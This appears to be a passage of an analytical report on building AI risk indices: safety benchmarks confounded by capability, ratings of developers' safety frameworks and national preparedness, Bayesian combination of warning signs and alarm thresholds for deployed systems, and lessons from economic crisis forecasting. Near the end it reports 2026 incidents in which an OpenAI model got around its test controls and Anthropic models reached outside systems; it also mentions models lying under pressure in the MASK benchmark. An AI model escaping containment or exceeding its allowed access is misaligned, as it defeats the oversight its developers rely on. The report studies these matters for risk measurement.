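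Many of the correlations were high. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated at about 0.8 with capability, so developers could raise a model's score just by making it more capable overall. On WMDP, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more about dangerous subjects. For calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy, the correlation depended on the formula. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, closely followed capability, while a measure of calibration error alone hardly did.

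This matters for any index that subtracts safety from capability. Put both scores on a scale with a variance of 1, and suppose they correlate 0.8. The safety score S then consists of 0.8C, where C is capability, and 0.6u, where u is whatever else the safety test measures. The index is

C − S = 0.2C − 0.6u

The analyst meant to give capability a weight of 1, but its effective weight is only 0.2. If capability increases and nothing else about the system changes, the safety score also rises, so the composite leaves out most of the added danger.

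Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers report these correlations and favour benchmarks on which capability alone doesn't improve the score. This is sensible advice for showing that a safety technique works, but it is less convincing as a general test of quality, because a benchmark that returned random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. An analyst should therefore also check that repeated runs give the same result. A benefit can also be real when the correlation is high. If more capable models give fewer false answers, users are better off, even if safety research didn't cause the improvement. Some of the correlation could also come from the shared trend over time.

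Later benchmarks separate safety from capability better. A 2025 paper by Ren and many of the same researchers introduced MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it says something else under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Concordia AI similarly found that reasoning models had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores. In the Center for AI Safety's results, Gemini 3 Pro came first on capability and ninth on the Risk Index, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and came first for safety.

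These comparisons are less formal than the 2024 study, and the last one involves only two models. They still suggest that the problem lies in particular benchmarks and that better ones can measure something distinct from capability.

### Rating developers and countries

Other composites rate those who manage AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the French organisation SaferAI, scores the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. The study records a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion, 780 entries in total.

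Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on every criterion:

| Dimension | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

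We get an overall ceiling of 54% by weighting the four dimensions equally. Companies could therefore score much higher without inventing anything new. But the ceiling for risk analysis was only 39%, so copying competitors would not be enough there.

Nested weights can leave an important criterion with little effect on the total score. Future of Life Institute's score sheet *Risk Identification* (2025) gives risk identification 25% of the total. Looking for previously unknown risks gets 20% of that, or 5% of the total, so a company that made no effort to find new dangers could still score 95% overall. Of the five companies on the sheet, OpenAI scored 3% on this criterion and the other four scored 0%. Stelling and colleagues, using closely matching criteria, also found that most companies scored near zero on it.

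Stelling and colleagues' ideal framework handles trade-offs better than their average does because it pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards have to reach a matching level, or the company should pause development or deployment. For example, a company might require much stronger theft protection once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. Excellent governance elsewhere would not make up for failing to meet that requirement.

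Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that companies may not keep them. Companies can also change their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which experts grade companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger limit. No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

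The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. On that scale, a company with five As and an F in existential safety would average 3.3, or about a B+, across six equally weighted domains. Reading the separate grades is safer than relying on the average.

Preparedness is different again because it concerns what happens around the developers and after something goes wrong. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 130 facts, such as whether the law requires companies to report AI incidents. It groups these facts into 22 indicators across six dimensions.

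This assessment uses no weights. Each indicator has conditions for five tiers, from D up to S, and a country gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. To reach Tier A on the standards indicator, a country needs national AI standards, participation in the relevant international committee, and at least one of three other arrangements. A country with national standards and all three other arrangements, but no seat on the committee, gets only Tier B, even though it meets four conditions and another country could reach Tier A with three. Such rules prevent an easy achievement from replacing an essential one, but someone still has to decide which conditions are essential.

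The World Internet Conference reports how often countries reach Tier S or A, which it describes as having relatively stable arrangements, but it publishes no overall score or ranking. Countries reach these tiers in 51% of assessments for institutions and organisation, but in only 34% for technical safety and evaluation and 27% for accountability. Sixteen of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, while five have them for controlling deployment. The researchers relied on public documents and recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, so a secretive country could be better prepared than its tiers suggest.

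None of these management and preparedness scores measures risk directly. Anthropic has a much higher framework score than Cohere, but it also builds far more capable models, so we can't tell from the score which company poses the greater danger. A country may also have strong institutions because it hosts many AI developers. In a risk composite, good management should lower the estimated chance that a dangerous ability causes harm, and preparedness should lower the estimated damage. If an analyst instead added everything up as separate points, paperwork could cancel out a danger that it does nothing to control.

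### Combining warning signs about a deployed system

The indicators so far describe models or institutions before anything has gone wrong. Once a system is in use, an operator may also see warning signs, such as unusual requests for access, gaps in the logs or complaints from users. None of these proves much alone, but the operator can combine them with Bayes' theorem.

The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it in a dangerous system divided by the probability of seeing it in a safe one. A sign that appears in 40% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones has a likelihood ratio of 2. The operator starts with the prior odds of danger and multiplies them by the ratio for each independent sign:

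new odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR_K

If the prior probability is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 32, which gives odds of 32 to 99, or a probability of about 24%. But the five signs might all repeat one fact, such as a single failed login that appears in an access log, a security alert, a dashboard and two staff reports. In that case only the first sign changes the odds, which rise to 2 to 99, or a probability of about 2%.

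| Separate facts behind the five signs | Odds multiplied by | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4% |

Even a small chance of a harmless common cause can greatly weaken the combined evidence. Suppose that 2% of the time, in safe and dangerous systems alike, a software fault sets off all five signs together. Otherwise the signs are independent, as before. The probability of seeing all five is about 3.0% in a dangerous system and 2.0% in a safe one. Their combined likelihood ratio drops from 32 to about 1.5, and the probability of danger is only 1.5%. This is the same problem as the shared errors in benchmark scores, and here too the remedy is to look for evidence that the fault couldn't have produced.

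Missing signs also change the odds. In the example, the absence of a sign has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the operator checks five signs and finds three, the odds are multiplied by 2³ × 0.75², or 4.5, and the probability is 4.3%. Finding only five of forty independent signs is reassuring, because even a safe system would show eight on average. A report that listed only the five would make the result look alarming.

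### Setting the alarm threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the loss that an alarm would have prevented if the danger is real. When the probability of danger is P, an alarm is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm:

P × M > (1 − P) × F

Rearranging gives the threshold:

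P > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising the alarm is a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Five independent signs would set off the alarm, but five copies of one sign would not. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.0%, and even the five copies would set off the alarm.

To see what this means in practice, imagine 10,000 deployed systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The operator checks each for the same five independent signs. In the last two columns, one false alarm costs 1 unit:

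| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous systems caught | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 20 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| At least two signs | 66 | 2,601 | 3,275 | 5,971 |
| At least three signs | 32 | 573 | 1,939 | 7,399 |
| At least four signs | 9 | 67 | 1,892 | 9,196 |
| All five signs | 1 | 3 | 1,983 | 9,901 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 20, the best rule is to raise an alarm only when at least four of the five signs are present. This rule catches only 9 of the 100 dangerous systems and reduces the total loss by just 5%, so the five weak signs help little here. If a miss counts as a loss of 100, two signs are enough to justify an alarm, although about 98% of alarms will be false.

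An operator can set a separate alarm threshold for each possible response, using the amount of harm that response would prevent as M. Reading a log takes little effort, so its threshold can be low. Restricting the system's access is more disruptive, and switching it off may interrupt work at a hospital or a business.

### How calibration goes wrong

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the systems given a 10% chance of being dangerous turn out to be dangerous. A composite that is calibrated today can become miscalibrated even if its formula stays the same.

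The prior probability of danger can change when people use the system differently. If a company moves a model from answering questions to managing bank accounts, the prior might rise from 1% to 5%. Five independent signs would then mean a 63% chance of danger instead of 24%. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier systems' capabilities depend on prompting, tools and the other software around them, so the same model can need different priors in different products.

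A change in reporting can weaken the signs. Suppose one sign is an incident report, and staff used to file them for 40% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. A new rule then requires staff to report minor problems too, and the figures rise to 80% and 60%. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.33. If the same happened to all five signs, together they would raise a 1% prior to 4% instead of 24%. The additional reports may well help people fix problems, but the old formula would now produce too many alarms.

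Reporting also affects the count of actual harms. The World Internet Conference cites an OECD database of media reports on AI incidents and hazards, which contains about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Wider use of AI, growing media interest and changes in how the OECD collects reports could all contribute to this growth, and the World Internet Conference warns against reading it as growth in actual incidents. If the number of records doubled while the true rate of incidents stayed the same, a perfectly calibrated risk index would appear to underestimate incidents by half.

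A correct alarm can look false in the records, because an operator who restricts a dangerous system in time may prevent the incident. To avoid this error, reviewers can investigate a random sample of systems, including some that triggered no alarm, and judge whether each was dangerous rather than whether harm occurred.

### What happened with economic crisis warnings

Economists have built composites of warning signs for decades and tested them against real crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (1998), Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart studied 76 currency crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. For each indicator, they chose a threshold and counted how often the indicator crossed it in the 24 months before a crisis and how often at other times.

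They ranked the indicators by noise-to-signal ratio, the false-alarm rate divided by the rate of correct signals. This is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. The best indicator was an overvalued currency, which gave a signal in about 25% of the months before a crisis and 5% of other months. A crisis followed 67% of these signals, compared with 28% of all months. Kaminsky later combined the signals into a composite, giving more weight to indicators with lower noise-to-signal ratios.

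These figures are probably too favourable, because they come from the same crises that the researchers used to choose the thresholds. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) reports a harder test, which examined how well someone in late 1996 could have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997 using three models proposed before it. Two of the models failed to give useful forecasts. The third, from Kaminsky and colleagues, was somewhat informative but still unreliable.

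Forecasts that International Monetary Fund staff had made in real time provided an even better test. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) reviewed them in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*. One long-range model did better than guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' scores. The evidence on another was unclear, and two short-range models from private firms generally did badly.

The financial crisis of 2008 was harder to anticipate. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) used conditions in 2006 and earlier to try to explain which of 107 countries suffered most. They couldn't link most of the commonly cited causes to the severity of the crisis in each country. Their task was easier than forecasting because they already knew that a crisis had occurred and when.

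One of these warning composites beat the alternatives on new data, which is some reason to build them. The record also shows that a good fit to past crises can be misleading. Building composites for AI risk is harder, because researchers have no comparable history of severe incidents and AI models change much faster than national economies do.

### Tests against later incidents

No one appears to have published a proper test of whether an AI risk composite predicts later incidents. Such a test would fix the scores in advance, define what counts as an incident and adjust for how much each system is used. The summaries from Concordia AI and the Center for AI Safety report scores and trends but don't include such a test.

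Events in 2026 allow a very informal check of Concordia AI's risk ratings. The World Internet Conference describes cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic crossed the boundaries of test environments and affected real systems. OpenAI's model got around its controls, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. These are the two developers whose model families Concordia AI had rated as consistently low-risk for both cyberattacks and loss of control.

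These incidents show why a risk composite should include exposure. A model that refuses most harmful requests can still cause harm when its own developer asks it to practise hacking and the barriers around it fail. The incidents don't refute the index, because its ratings were for earlier models and tests of a model's hacking ability create dangers that ordinary use doesn't. The two companies also published their findings, and a less open developer might have had similar incidents that nobody heard about.

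A proper test would need many more cases. Suppose analysts divide models into two equally used groups, and the group with the higher risk scores causes two-thirds of incidents. They would need about 70 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many is feasible for fraud or minor failures of AI agents. Waiting for 70 catastrophes would be unacceptable, so for the gravest risks analysts will have to rely on near misses and less serious incidents with similar causes. Even those records are scarce, since only 6 of the 24 countries assessed by the World Internet Conference have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.
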